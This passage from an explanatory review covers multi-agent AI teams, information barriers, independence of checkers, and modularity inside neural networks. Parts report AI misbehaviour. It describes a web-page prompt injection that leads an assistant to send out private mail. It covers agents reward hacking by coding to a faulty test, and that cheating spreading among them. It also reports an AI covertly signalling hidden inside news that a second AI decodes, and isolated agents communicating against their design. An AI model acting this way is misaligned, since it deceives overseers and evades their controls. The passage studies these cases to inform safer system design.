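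To find out whether the loss came from dividing the work or from the extra planning, Yang and Shi added another control. One agent went through the same cycle of planning and review in a single context, under the same token limit as the team. They ran it on the two combinations below 45% and on the one closest to the threshold:

| Company and model | Single agent | Single agent with planning and review | Team | Team's gain over the single agent without a token limit |
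|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone company, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 34.0% | 36.0% | 12.0% | +0.7 points |
| Phone company, GPT-5 nano | 32.7% | 27.3% | 19.3% | −10.0 points |
| Airline, GPT-5 nano | 42.7% | 45.3% | 45.3% | +1.3 points |

For the phone company, the extra planning had no clear effect in one context, and the team did worse than the agent that planned alone. In the first row, the team caught up without a token limit, but it then wrote 5.5 times as many tokens as the single agent. Across all 13 combinations, about three quarters of the team's loss came from conversations in which it ran out of tokens.

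An information barrier probably explains part of the damage. Only the database agent had the tool definitions, so the orchestrator had to give orders without knowing which tools existed or what inputs they took. About 13% of its orders to change the database named a tool that didn't exist, and the database agent carried out only 25% exactly as given. When Yang and Shi showed the orchestrator the definitions in a small trial, the share carried out exactly rose to 72%. Their plan was to repair the system and rerun it if this share was below 90%, but they didn't repeat the full experiment.

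The study is therefore strong evidence against this team and weaker evidence against teams in general. The tie also depended on which model played the customer. When a different model played that role, the team beat the single agent by 10 points on the airline tasks with GPT-5 nano.

### Whether gains shrink as models improve

A model that already does a task almost perfectly has little to gain from a team, so gains on any fixed set of tasks must eventually shrink as models improve. Kim and colleagues' threshold suggests that this happens early, and Yu and colleagues' results on separate contexts loosely support this. Yang and Shi estimated that a team's gain falls by 0.41 points for each additional point of single-agent capability, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of 1.51 to a rise of 0.68, which is too wide to establish whether the gain falls or rises.

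Very weak models may also gain little. The team of agents that Jwalapuram and colleagues designed by hand raised GPT-5's score by almost 40 points and the weaker gpt-oss-120b's by 10. It didn't help GPT-4o, because GPT-4o kept making mistakes when looking up prices and calculating. The gain from dividing the work well may therefore rise with capability at first, as agents become able to do their parts, and then fall once one agent can do the whole job.

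Teams also depend on their members sharing what they find. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the best possible group result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%, although both had instructions to maximise the group's revenue. Several capable models withheld information they could have shared without any loss to themselves, which created barriers that nobody had designed. Small incentives for sharing improved the results. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) also reports that two coding models working together did worse than one alone.

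Developers' reports on larger teams are mixed too. *WybeCoder* (Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues, 2026), from a group led by researchers at Meta, describes a system in which models write programs along with computer-checked proofs that the programs work. The divided version splits a proof into separate goals and assigns them to different agents, using up to 128 agents per problem. An agent that judges its goal impossible to prove can request a change to the program, and the system keeps any finished proofs that still apply. In the undivided version, 16 agents each attempt the whole problem independently, and the problem counts as solved if any of them succeeds.

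| Model | Problems solved, undivided | Problems solved, divided |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.1% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5 | 64.6% | 57.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.3% | 51.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.6% | 57.7% |

The undivided version scored higher with three of the four models, although the divided version was allowed twice as many turns in total. In this experiment, extra samples of the whole task generally helped more than dividing it. Only the model with the lowest undivided score did better with division. This fits the idea that stronger models need division less, but four models are too few to establish a trend.

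Dividing the work among several agents may keep its advantage on the hardest problems. On complicated sorting programs, Gloeckle and colleagues saw the divided system keep improving its work over hundreds of calls to the model, though they call this evidence anecdotal. Better models can do more of today's tasks alone, but people also give them longer and harder tasks, on which a single agent may again fail most of the time. The experiments so far mostly keep the tasks fixed while the models improve, so they don't show whether the gains from dividing the work shrink when the tasks get harder too.

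## Barriers that contain errors and keep checks independent

A barrier can be worth having even if it makes a system slower or less successful at its task. If each part has access only to what it needs, a mistake or a leak does less damage. And if a checker doesn't share the author's errors, its approval is better evidence that the work is correct.

Human institutions use barriers for both purposes. Banks forbid their advisory staff to share what they know with the bank's traders. Secret services divide up classified information so that one traitor can betray only part of it. Some journals hide authors' names from reviewers so that a famous name can't sway them, and in double-blind drug trials neither the investigators nor the patients know who got the drug. Waites gives these examples in *Artificial Organisations* (2026) and notes, as Miller and Drexler did, that software can enforce such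 barriers more strictly than rules for people can.

### Access only where a part needs it

Suppose a firm has ten software components, each of which handles one client's file, and each has a 1% chance per year of being breached. The chance of at least one breach in a year is 9.6%. If every component can open every file, a breach exposes all ten, for an average of 0.96 files exposed per year. If each component can open only its own file, breaches are just as frequent, but the average falls to 0.1. Security engineers call limiting each component to the access it needs the principle of least privilege.

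Separating abilities can also prevent some kinds of harm. An AI assistant that reads web pages may encounter instructions to send its owner's private letters to a stranger, and it may follow them because a language model receives both instructions and data as text. This attack requires private data, untrusted text and a way to send messages out. *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* (Hyland, Jarne Ornia et al., 2026) proposes dividing these among three agents. One summarises the private mail under strict rules, another reads the web in isolation, and a third sends only messages that a checker has approved. The attack must then cross an interface between agents, where somebody can log it or block it.

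This protection slows down the owner's requests. Even a simple one like "tell Anna when the restaurant opens" now involves several agents and a check. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a book chapter on how to accommodate AI in human institutions, defends the same tradeoff in the US Constitution, which gave officials limited powers and set institutions against one another. The chapter argues that avoiding the worst outcomes is worth some loss of speed and efficiency.

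### Three reviewers

Suppose three reviewers check a document, and each misses 20% of the errors in it. If their misses are independent, all three miss a given error with probability

$$0.2^3=0.008,$$

or 8 times in 1,000. If they all miss exactly the same errors, the figure is 200 in 1,000, and the second and third reviewers contribute nothing.

Most real cases lie in between. Let $b$ be the share of errors that none of the reviewers can see, perhaps because they all had the same training. If each still misses 20% overall, and their other misses are independent, the chance that all three miss an error is

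$$b+(1-b)\left(\frac{0.2-b}{1-b}\right)^3.$$

| Errors that no reviewer can see | Errors that all three miss, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| 2% | 26 |
| 10% | 101 |
| 20% (fully shared misses) | 200 |

If all reviewers share a blind spot that covers 2% of errors, most of the benefit of using several reviewers remains, but the number of errors that get through more than triples. Adding reviewers doesn't help with the blind spot, so even ten would miss those 20 errors in 1,000.

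Reviewers can also share errors by reading one another's verdicts. A reviewer who learns that two colleagues have passed a document may sensibly discount her own mild doubt and pass it too. Her verdict may well be more accurate for having seen theirs, which is consistent with Good's theorem that free information never harms an ideal reasoner on average. But if her supervisor receives only "pass" or "fail" from each reviewer, he sees three passes and no sign of her doubt. The barrier between reviewers is for the supervisor's benefit, and he would need it less if they sent him their evidence as well as their verdicts.

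### Separate judges with the same errors

A barrier between reviewers stops them from copying one another, but it doesn't remove errors that they already have in common. Panels of language models that judge other models' answers have many of these. *SynthAVE* and similar work express the problem as an effective number of judges,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho},$$

where $n$ is the number of judges and $\bar\rho$ the average correlation between their errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judges with an average correlation of 0.36 were worth about 2.6 independent ones. At that correlation, even an infinite panel would be worth only 2.8. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) were worth 2.18, and all nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

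Using different models as judges makes their errors somewhat less correlated. In *SynthAVE*, errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. But in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

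Checks are least independent when the checkers are copies of one model. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a run in which 30 agents began building a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. Agents with the same weights and similar instructions tend to make the same choices, including bad ones, and keeping their contexts separate won't change that. To get independent checks, a builder needs different models, different evidence or a different kind of test, such as running the code.

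### A writer, a fact-checker and a critic

Waites built a writing system that gives its checkers different evidence. An agent called the Composer drafts a text from source documents. The Corroborator compares the draft with the sources and rejects it if any claim lacks support. The Critic then scores the draft out of 100 without seeing the sources, which it has no function to retrieve. Waites withholds them because a reviewer who knows that good evidence exists may find a claim convincing even if the draft never presents that evidence. Drafts go back to the Composer until the Critic's score reaches a threshold, typically 85.

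The system completed 327 of 474 writing tasks. The Corroborator checked 733 drafts and marked 52% as fabricated, meaning at least one claim had no support in the sources. In 98 projects with full review cycles, the Critic's score rose by an average of 25 points, or 79%, from the first draft to the last. In one project, the Composer had to write a literature review from only a list of search results. It invented themes at first, but by the fourth draft it refused to do so and proposed alternatives.

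These results don't establish that the barrier helped, because there was no control group. Drafts might improve just as much if the Critic could read the sources, or if one agent wrote, checked and revised everything. Scores were likely to rise anyway, because the Critic that gave them also raised the objections the Composer was trying to meet, and revision normally stopped only when that Critic was satisfied. Waites takes the nearly even split between accepted and rejected drafts as a sign of real quality control, but a coin toss would also split them about evenly. Judging the quality control would require knowing how often the Corroborator was right, which no independent panel checked.

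All the agents also ran on models from one family, Claude 4.5, so the Composer and the Corroborator could misread a source in the same way. The system drafted the paper about itself with access to theories about institutions, which may have shaped its refusal. Waites acknowledges these problems and proposes the right experiment, comparing the system with a single agent and with a version that merely tells the Critic not to look at the sources.

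### Cheating that spreads between neighbours

There is better evidence that errors spread when agents can see one another's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Vaid told the agents not to write code aimed at particular tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. Working alone, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated this way 7% of the time. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% when the record held only honest work.

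Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, with no labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Cheating reached 26% of agents in networks where an agent's neighbours were also one another's neighbours, and 34% where the links were random. This difference is consistent with clusters containing errors, but the experiment had little power to detect it. The spread also depended on the task, since all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second of the networks' two problems.

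In another experiment, catching cheats didn't stop cheating from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the cheats stayed in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one cheated themselves. Removing rejected work from view might work better, but Vaid leaves that for later research.

A narrow handoff did seem to reduce cheating. Some agents saw an accepted cheat in their first record and then received a new problem with an empty record. When they continued in the same conversation, 70% cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of those whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated if the first agent had seen the accepted cheat and 32% if its record had been empty. Losing information makes handoffs harmful in office work, but it helped here because most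 of what the notes left out was the influence of a bad example.

But a barrier that blocks bad examples may also block warnings. After three rounds, 30% of agents were cheating in networks where the honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12% in networks where the honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty. An interface that passed on warnings but not code might therefore work better than either full sharing or none, at least on this task.

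The need for such a barrier also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, so hiding the cheat would have prevented nothing. Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking of models may change with the setting.

### Bounded multi-agent systems

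Hyland and colleagues generalize these ideas, proposing that developers build capable AI systems out of agents with deliberate limits on their information, computing power, authority or tools. For example, one agent could make plans but be unable to act on them, while another could carry out the plans but be unable to change them. The proposal resembles Drexler's network of AI services, but its components are agents that plan and respond to incentives.

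The argument's first premise is that serious harm requires a combination of abilities that useful work doesn't need together in one place. This is true of the email attack, but Hyland and colleagues concede that planning, persuasion and technical knowledge can serve both good and bad ends. For such abilities, they would separate knowledge from authority and proposals from approval.

The interfaces must also carry only what their designers intend. Foresight Institute recounts an experiment in which an AI had bad inside news about Microsoft that it wasn't supposed to reveal, though it was free to discuss the weather. When asked about the shares, it mentioned clouds on the horizon. A second AI correctly decoded the warning, but a human reading the messages would have seen nothing wrong.

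Even if every component keeps to its own rules, the whole may still be unsafe. If $P_1,\ldots,P_n$ are the guarantees for the separate components and $G$ is the property that the whole system should have, then in general

$$P_1\wedge\cdots\wedge P_n\;\not\Rightarrow\;G.$$

Suppose one component of a medical system may release patients' dates of birth and another their postcodes, both without names. Each component obeys its rule, but someone who gets both releases may be able to identify a patient. Hyland and colleagues say that without theorems about when such guarantees combine, modularity is only an engineering heuristic.

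The last premise is that the components fail independently. If an attacker has to fool three agents and has a 10% chance with each, the chance of fooling all three is 1 in 1,000 if their failures are independent. If all three are copies of one model and the same trick works on each, the chance could be as high as 1 in 10. Shared weaknesses therefore undermine containment as well as checking.

Hyland and colleagues expect such systems to have less general capability for the same amount of computing, and they accept this for the sake of safety. They also warn that a coordinator with access to everything would recreate the single powerful agent the design was supposed to avoid.

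### Who puts up the barriers

These are good reasons for builders to impose barriers, but much weaker reasons to expect barriers to develop unaided, because the people who benefit are often outside the system. A supervisor wants independent verdicts and a client wants her file kept private, but an agent trained only to finish tasks quickly gains nothing from either. Hyland and colleagues acknowledge that commercial incentives have so far favoured single, broad models and that their approach "is not the default."

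Disasters could eventually eliminate systems without containment, leaving the compartmentalised ones. Something like this may have happened among banks and secret services. But it requires failures severe enough to eliminate a design and frequent enough to do so before the design changes for other reasons. Even then, people would probably add the barriers after seeing others fail.

Agents sometimes divide work without being told how. When Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents build a game together, those running on Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview mostly kept to their own files, which avoided conflicts between their changes. Agents running on the newer Claude Sonnet 5 worked on shared files and still got most of their changes accepted. Working in separate files looks like a way of coping with poor coordination, and a model that coordinates better may need it less. This separation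 also created little or no information barrier, since the agents shared a forum and a code repository.

Agents may also gain by getting around a barrier. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated communicated anyway and reached milestones none could have reached alone. Where sharing helps agents reach their goals, a barrier will last only if somebody enforces it, which becomes harder as the agents get better at evading it.

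## Whether modules form inside trained neural networks

The neurons inside a language model are small units that each combine their inputs according to the model's weights and pass on a number. Nobody enforces barriers between them. If they form modules that nobody designed, training must have produced those modules.

### Counting links and removing parts

One way to look for modules is to treat the neurons as points and the connections as links, and to calculate the score $Q$ used for evolved networks, which compares the share of links inside each group with the share expected by chance. Take two triangles joined by one link. There are seven links, three of them inside each triangle, and each triangle has seven of the 14 link ends, so

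$$Q=2\left[\frac{3}{7}-\left(\frac{7}{14}\right)^2\right]\approx 0.36.$$

Putting all six points into one group scores 0. Moving the corner with the extra link into the other triangle's group scores 0.12.

$Q$ measures only how the links cluster, and clusters needn't have distinct functions. To test for distinct functions directly, researchers use removal tests, in which they switch off some neurons, or hold them at a typical value, and see which abilities fail. If removing one group ruins French but not arithmetic, and removing another does the reverse, the two abilities depend on different neurons.

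Even this pattern can mislead. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* cites work showing that removing one part at a time can give a biased picture of what causes what. For example, if two groups of neurons can each do the same job, removing either one alone does no harm, so the test misses both.

A removal test also detects specialisation, which isn't quite the same as modularity. Neurons in the same layer of a language model have no direct connections to each other, so a hundred of them could all help process grammar without forming a tightly connected group.

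### Early evidence from small networks

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) looked for modules in the links between neurons. They used the normalised cut, which adds up the share of each group's connection strength that leads outside the group. Lower values mean clearer modules, and the two triangles score $1/7+1/7\approx0.29$. They divided each network into 12 groups, so a thoroughly mixed network would score about $12\times11/12=11$. Simple networks for recognising handwritten digits and clothing scored between 10.2 and 10.4 before training, and training lowered the score under nearly every setting.

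Some of this modularity could come from having a few strong weights among many weak ones, regardless of where they are. Filan and colleagues therefore shuffled the weights within each layer and compared the trained network with 50 shuffled versions. Networks were usually more modular than their shuffled versions if they were trained with dropout, which randomly switches neurons off, or pruning, which removed up to 90% of the weights. Convolutional networks trained on small colour photographs mostly weren't, unless they were trained with both. But six larger image networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet were more modular than 99 of 100 shuffled versions.

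Networks trained to add two digits in a picture became more modular, relative to shuffled versions of themselves, than networks trained on pictures whose halves showed the same digit. Adding lets separate neurons handle each half before the network combines the results. The two groups did not differ on the unadjusted score.

These effects are modest. An earlier version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular*, describes trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". Five of its ten networks for colour photographs were less modular than all 320 of their shuffled versions.

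Removal tests gave clearer results. In 2019, neuroscientists trained one recurrent network of 256 units on 20 simple tasks from animal experiments, such as remembering a direction or comparing two stimuli. The units formed clusters, each active in a particular set of tasks. Removing one cluster mainly impaired performance on tasks that required a response away from the stimulus, while another cluster served both immediate and delayed comparisons. The clusters therefore corresponded to steps that several tasks shared. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* later found such reusable building blocks in similar networks. Salatiello suggests a link with simulated evolution, where goals that share subproblems produce modules.

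The 2019 group also trained 256 versions of the network with different settings. Most versions whose units had no upper limit on their responses formed more than five clusters. About 80% of the versions whose units' responses levelled off formed only two, the minimum the method allowed. The tasks were the same, so whether clusters formed depended largely on this technical detail of the units.

Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, found that vision networks trained to recognise both faces and objects came to process them separately, although they were not designed to. Other visual categories separated to varying degrees. Training on named categories may not be necessary. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* examined a network trained only to tell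 views of one image from views of any other. It still contained units selective for particular categories, and removing different sets of these units impaired recognition in different ways.

### Language, logic, objects and people

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) extended removal tests to six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The 46 tasks covered language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), reasoning about physical objects, and reasoning about people. The researchers associate each of these four kinds of task with a different network in the human brain.

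Every task consisted of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each neuron $i$, they calculated

$$a_i=(z_i-z_i')\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i},$$

where $z_i$ and $z_i'$ are the neuron's activity on the two problems, and $m$ measures how strongly the model prefers the correct answer. A neuron scores highly if it responds to the difference between the problems and the answer depends on its response. They then compared the top 0.1% of neurons for each task. The overlap averaged 12.9% between tasks of the same kind and 3.0% between tasks of different kinds. Sorting the tasks by overlap alone came close to recovering the four kinds.

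To test whether these neurons mattered, Han and colleagues replaced the activity of one task's top neurons while the model worked on another task.

| Source of the replaced neurons | Accuracy lost on other tasks of the same kind | Accuracy lost on tasks of other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

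The average loss was 25.9% within a kind and 2.5% between kinds. The within-kind average mostly reflects formal reasoning, which accounts for 380 of its 580 pairs of tasks. The separation is weaker for physical and social reasoning. Even two tasks of the same kind have mostly different top neurons.

GPT-2, an old model that can't do the reasoning tasks, showed only a broad division between language and everything else. Since GPT-2 still represents the meanings of words about objects and people, the finer divisions seem to depend on being able to reason.

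Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) reached a more negative conclusion about modules for academic subjects in *Decodable But Not Detachable*. They measured the average activity of 939,008 neurons, in three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on four subject areas: quantitative subjects, biomedicine, the humanities and elementary science. They then divided each neuron's average for each area by the sum of its four averages, so a neuron with no preference would have a share of 25% for each. No neuron had a share above 60% for any area.

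When they compared English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code instead, about 1% of neurons passed that threshold. Removing the 2% of neurons most selective for one of these four typically made each correct token in it 6 to 29 times less likely, beyond the effect of removing neurons at random. The other three were almost unaffected, and the four sets shared almost no neurons.

Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to the training data. Chinese and English texts share few tokens, so they adjust different weights, whereas questions about biology and physics are both written in academic English. The training data can't be the whole explanation if Han and colleagues are right, because their tasks about objects and people were both in ordinary English prose.

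The two results conflict less than they seem to. Removing neurons selective for an academic subject did up to 2.4 times as much damage to that subject as to the others, while Han and colleagues found ratios of about 4 for physical and social reasoning. Han and colleagues also used much larger models, and they chose neurons by their effect on the answer rather than by their average activity, which matters because a neuron can be active for every subject but decisive for only one.

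The groups also don't always match the labels researchers give them. Removing the "code" neurons lowered scores on school mathematics problems by 16 to 24 percentage points more than removing random neurons did, although the problems were in English. Removing the "English" neurons had a comparable effect in only one of the three models.

### How a mixture of experts divides the work

When a token reaches a mixture-of-experts layer, the router multiplies the token's current representation by a table of learned weights and gets a score for each expert. It then converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. With four experts and scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, these are about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. If two experts are active per token, the layer runs only the first two and returns

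$$0.64\,E_1(x)+0.24\,E_2(x).$$

The other two experts do nothing for this token, which saves computation. The models in *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) have 128 experts per layer with eight active at a time, so a model with 14 billion parameters uses about 1 billion of them for each token.

Left to itself, a router tends to send nearly everything to a few experts, and the rest learn little. Developers therefore commonly add a penalty to the training objective:

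$$n\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_iP_i,$$

where $n$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ the share of tokens that expert $i$ receives and $P_i$ the average number that the router assigns to it. With four experts and one active per token, equal use gives a penalty of 1. Sending every token to one expert with full weight gives 4.

This rule affects what the experts can specialise in. Training often calculates the penalty over only a few documents at a time. If those documents are all about medicine, an expert reserved for medicine would receive most of the tokens and raise the penalty, so the router learns to spread medical words across all the experts. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) shows with a simplified model that balancing pushes the router to ignore whatever the texts in a batch have in common.

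### What the experts specialise in

Wang, Bhagia and Min grouped tokens by the experts that a standard mixture-of-experts model used for them, and found groups such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) had a language model describe hundreds of experts and tested the descriptions on new text. They conclude that experts perform narrow operations, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX.

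In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) argue that most experts have several unrelated specialities. For each expert in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, they found the 20 features of the text that best predicted its use, then sorted the features into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert on a single subject would have all 20 features in one cluster, and random assignment would spread them over about 16.6 clusters. The actual average was 11.3, closer to random assignment than to a single subject.

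Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick are more sceptical. They point out that the router's scores are a linear function of the token's representation, so similar representations must go to similar experts. On this view, specialisation reflects how the whole model arranges its representations, and people often can't interpret it. When different models solved the same mathematics question, their patterns of expert use overlapped by about 60%, no more than for unrelated questions.

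Much of the disagreement may come from treating the expert as the unit of analysis. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ranked individual neurons in six models by how much they contributed to the output on chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code. The top 6.25% of neurons overlapped by 58% to 74% between two samples of the same kind of text, compared with 15% to 24% between samples of different kinds.

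Neurons that mattered for only one kind of text were concentrated in a minority of experts. On average, 13% to 23% of experts had an unusually large share of the neurons for a given kind, and together they held 66% to 83% of them. The router also sent more of that text to these experts. But these experts also contained neurons for other kinds of text. An expert can therefore receive an unusually large amount of medical text without being dedicated to medicine, which would explain why some researchers find specialisation by subject and others don't.

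### Taking experts out and putting them back

Wang, Bhagia and Min found that a standard mixture-of-experts model did worse when they kept only the experts most relevant to a task. Keeping 32 of the 128 experts lowered scores by about 10 percentage points, and keeping 16 lowered them by about 15. This suggests that the experts are not separate specialists, because if they were, someone who wanted a model only for mathematics could keep the relevant experts and delete the rest.

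They then trained a model called EMO with an additional rule that the router first chose a pool of experts for each document, and every token in the document had to use experts from that pool. The size of the pool varied at random. They also calculated the balancing penalty over many documents, so that different documents could use different experts. Nobody labelled the documents by subject, but EMO's experts came to specialise in areas such as health, politics, and reviews of films and books. With EMO, keeping 32 experts lowered scores by only about 1 point, and keeping 16 lowered them by about 3.

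This separability slightly reduced the complete EMO model's performance. Wang, Bhagia and Min say the model matches the standard mixture, but it scored lower on four of five sets of tests, by up to 1.9 points. When they trained a group of 32 experts further and put it back, the full model improved, but it did not perform as well as the group on its own. A fairly simple training rule can therefore determine whether the same architecture produces experts that work separately or experts that rely on one another.

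Removing parts of a standard mixture-of-experts model works better if the cuts ignore the boundaries between experts. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues kept the 75% of neurons that mattered most across several kinds of text, regardless of which expert they were in, and their six models retained on average 91% to 98% of their original performance. This method makes a model smaller, but it doesn't produce parts that anyone could train or use separately.

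### Several features on the same neurons

Clean modules are also unlikely if single neurons respond to several unrelated features. Suppose a layer has two neurons but has to record three features. On a plot of one neuron's activity against the other's, each feature can have its own direction, 120 degrees from the other two. A feature of strength 1 then also registers as −0.5 in each of the other two directions, which the network can ignore by treating negative readings as zero. But if two features are present together, each registers as only 0.5. This arrangement, called superposition, lets a network store more features than it has neurons, as long as the features rarely occur together. In this example, removing the neuron on the horizontal axis would distort all three features.

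Interference therefore both encourages and discourages modules. Han and colleagues suggest that it favours separate neurons for different kinds of reasoning, because a model may need several kinds at once. To predict the end of a detective novel, for example, the model has to follow the clues, the motives and the path of a bullet. Lasy and colleagues use interference to explain why an expert would combine unrelated specialities, since features that seldom occur together can share weights with little interference. Both explanations can be right, but the groups would then depend on what tends to occur together in text, which needn't match human categories.

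Mixtures of experts seem to reduce the sharing of neurons between concepts. Herbst and colleagues tested whether a single neuron could identify a concept such as a part of speech. The best neurons in experts did this better than those in ordinary networks, and the advantage grew as models activated a smaller fraction of their experts. A mixture that used 1 billion parameters per token outperformed an ordinary network with 7 billion, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

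The neurons in each group are also not confined to a small part of the network. In Han and colleagues' models, the neurons for all four kinds of task were mostly in the same middle and later layers, though some language neurons were in early layers. Armstrong and colleagues found that neurons selective for Spanish and Chinese were most common in the last layers, while those for English and code were spread throughout. When compressed, their models store weights in blocks of 128 neurons, and every block contained selective neurons. Modules could still exist, but nobody could isolate one by cutting out a layer or a block.

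### Training with very few connections

Researchers can force a network to use fewer connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025) trained small language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

For each of 20 simple tasks, researchers searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could still do the task. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. One circuit, which closes quoted text with a single or double quotation mark as appropriate, needs only 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another records its type, and a later step copies the type to the end. Such circuits still worked when the researchers held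 everything else in the network at its average value, and removing only the circuits severely impaired the network's performance on the tasks.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that many of the remaining weights have an understandable role of their own. In ordinary models, a single weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each.

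The separation is incomplete. The four main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only nine of them. In harder tasks, some concepts were spread across parts that also did other work. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability. Gao and colleagues could make models both more capable and easier to understand by enlarging them while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed, but they don't expect this kind of training ever to be as efficient as ordinary training.

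Evolved networks performed better with a penalty on connections, but these language models did worse as their weights became sparser. Current computers also handle dense tables of weights very efficiently, so developers have little reason to leave connections out.

### Whether the parts have barriers

Ordinary training evidently produces specialised groups of neurons, at least in capable models. It is less clear that the groups are modules, because the removal tests on large language models don't measure whether neurons in a group interact mainly with one another. The best measurements of connections come from much smaller image networks and show only weak clustering.

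There is even less evidence of barriers. In a standard language model, each layer adds its results to a running list of numbers for every token:

$$r_{\text{next}}=r+\Delta_{\text{attention}}+\Delta_{\text{feed-forward}}.$$

The attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward step contains the neurons or experts discussed above. Later layers can read the whole list, so anything one specialised group writes there is available to every group after it. Armstrong and colleagues could identify the academic subject of a question from the model's activity with more than 85% accuracy, although no neurons were reserved for the subject.

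Experts in a mixture read from the same list, and the choice of expert can depend on the surrounding text. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick placed the word "apple" in an everyday passage and in one about programming. The first layer used mostly the same experts for the word in both passages, while later layers increasingly used different ones.

A specialised group of neurons might still use little of the information available to it, which would in effect be a barrier. Removal tests can't detect this. If a model still handles English after its Spanish neurons are removed, its English processing doesn't depend on them, but it might still use their output when they are working. A better test would change a physical fact in a story, such as whether a window was open, and check whether the neurons for social reasoning respond when the fact bears on a character's motive. Han and colleagues point out that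 such tracing is possible in language models because researchers can observe every neuron and connection.

Sparse networks come closer to having barriers, because a neuron with only a few connections receives no input from most of the list. In Gao and colleagues' models, however, the training procedure imposed that limit on connections at every step. Training without the limit leaves nearly all the connections in place.

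## Whether generality favours one system or many specialists

A single trained network can hold many skills with few barriers between them. In 2019, when most AI systems did only one kind of task, Drexler doubted that one network could handle a very broad range of tasks. He expected general AI to consist of many narrower systems that call on one another. If he was right, a system will need more modules as it becomes more general. But if what a system learns from one task helps with many others, generality favours training a single network on all of them.

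### Drexler's case from breadth

Drexler's premise is that broad competence consists of narrower competences, which a system should learn in depth and then use wherever they apply. In one of his examples, a self-driving car trained only on driving may not learn to expect a child to chase a ball into the road, because this seldom happens. Children often chase balls in playgrounds, however, so a component that had studied human behaviour in general could supply this knowledge to the car and to any other system that deals with people.

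This is a good argument against training a driving system only on roads, but it doesn't settle whether the knowledge about children belongs in a separate component. A single network trained on both roads and playgrounds would have that knowledge too.

He also argued that training a system on one task does little to improve its performance on distant ones. Researchers in 2017 had trouble getting knowledge to transfer even between similar games, so he saw no compelling advantage in training one system on conversation, driving and AI research together. He expected diminishing returns from extending a single system to the whole range of human knowledge.

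His remaining premise is that no single objective can cover all tasks. End-to-end training needs a measure of success, and different tasks have different measures. Drexler mentions agents that learn several Atari video games, whose scores researchers couldn't simply add up. Suppose a good score is 20 points in one game and 30,000 in another. A system that maximises the total gains more from a 1% improvement in the second game, worth 300 points, than from doubling its score in the first. The researchers had to keep adjusting the scores to make such a system learn both games. It is harder still to measure conversation and driving on a common scale.

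A collection of specialists can nevertheless be general as a whole. Drexler pictures every possible task as a point in a space, with similar tasks close together and each service covering a region like a tile. When a task arrives, the system could represent it as a list of numbers and look for the service with the most similar list. If the task falls into a gap between tiles, a service that develops other services trains a new one to cover it. Each service can stay narrow, as long as there are enough of them.

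### Ideas that span several services

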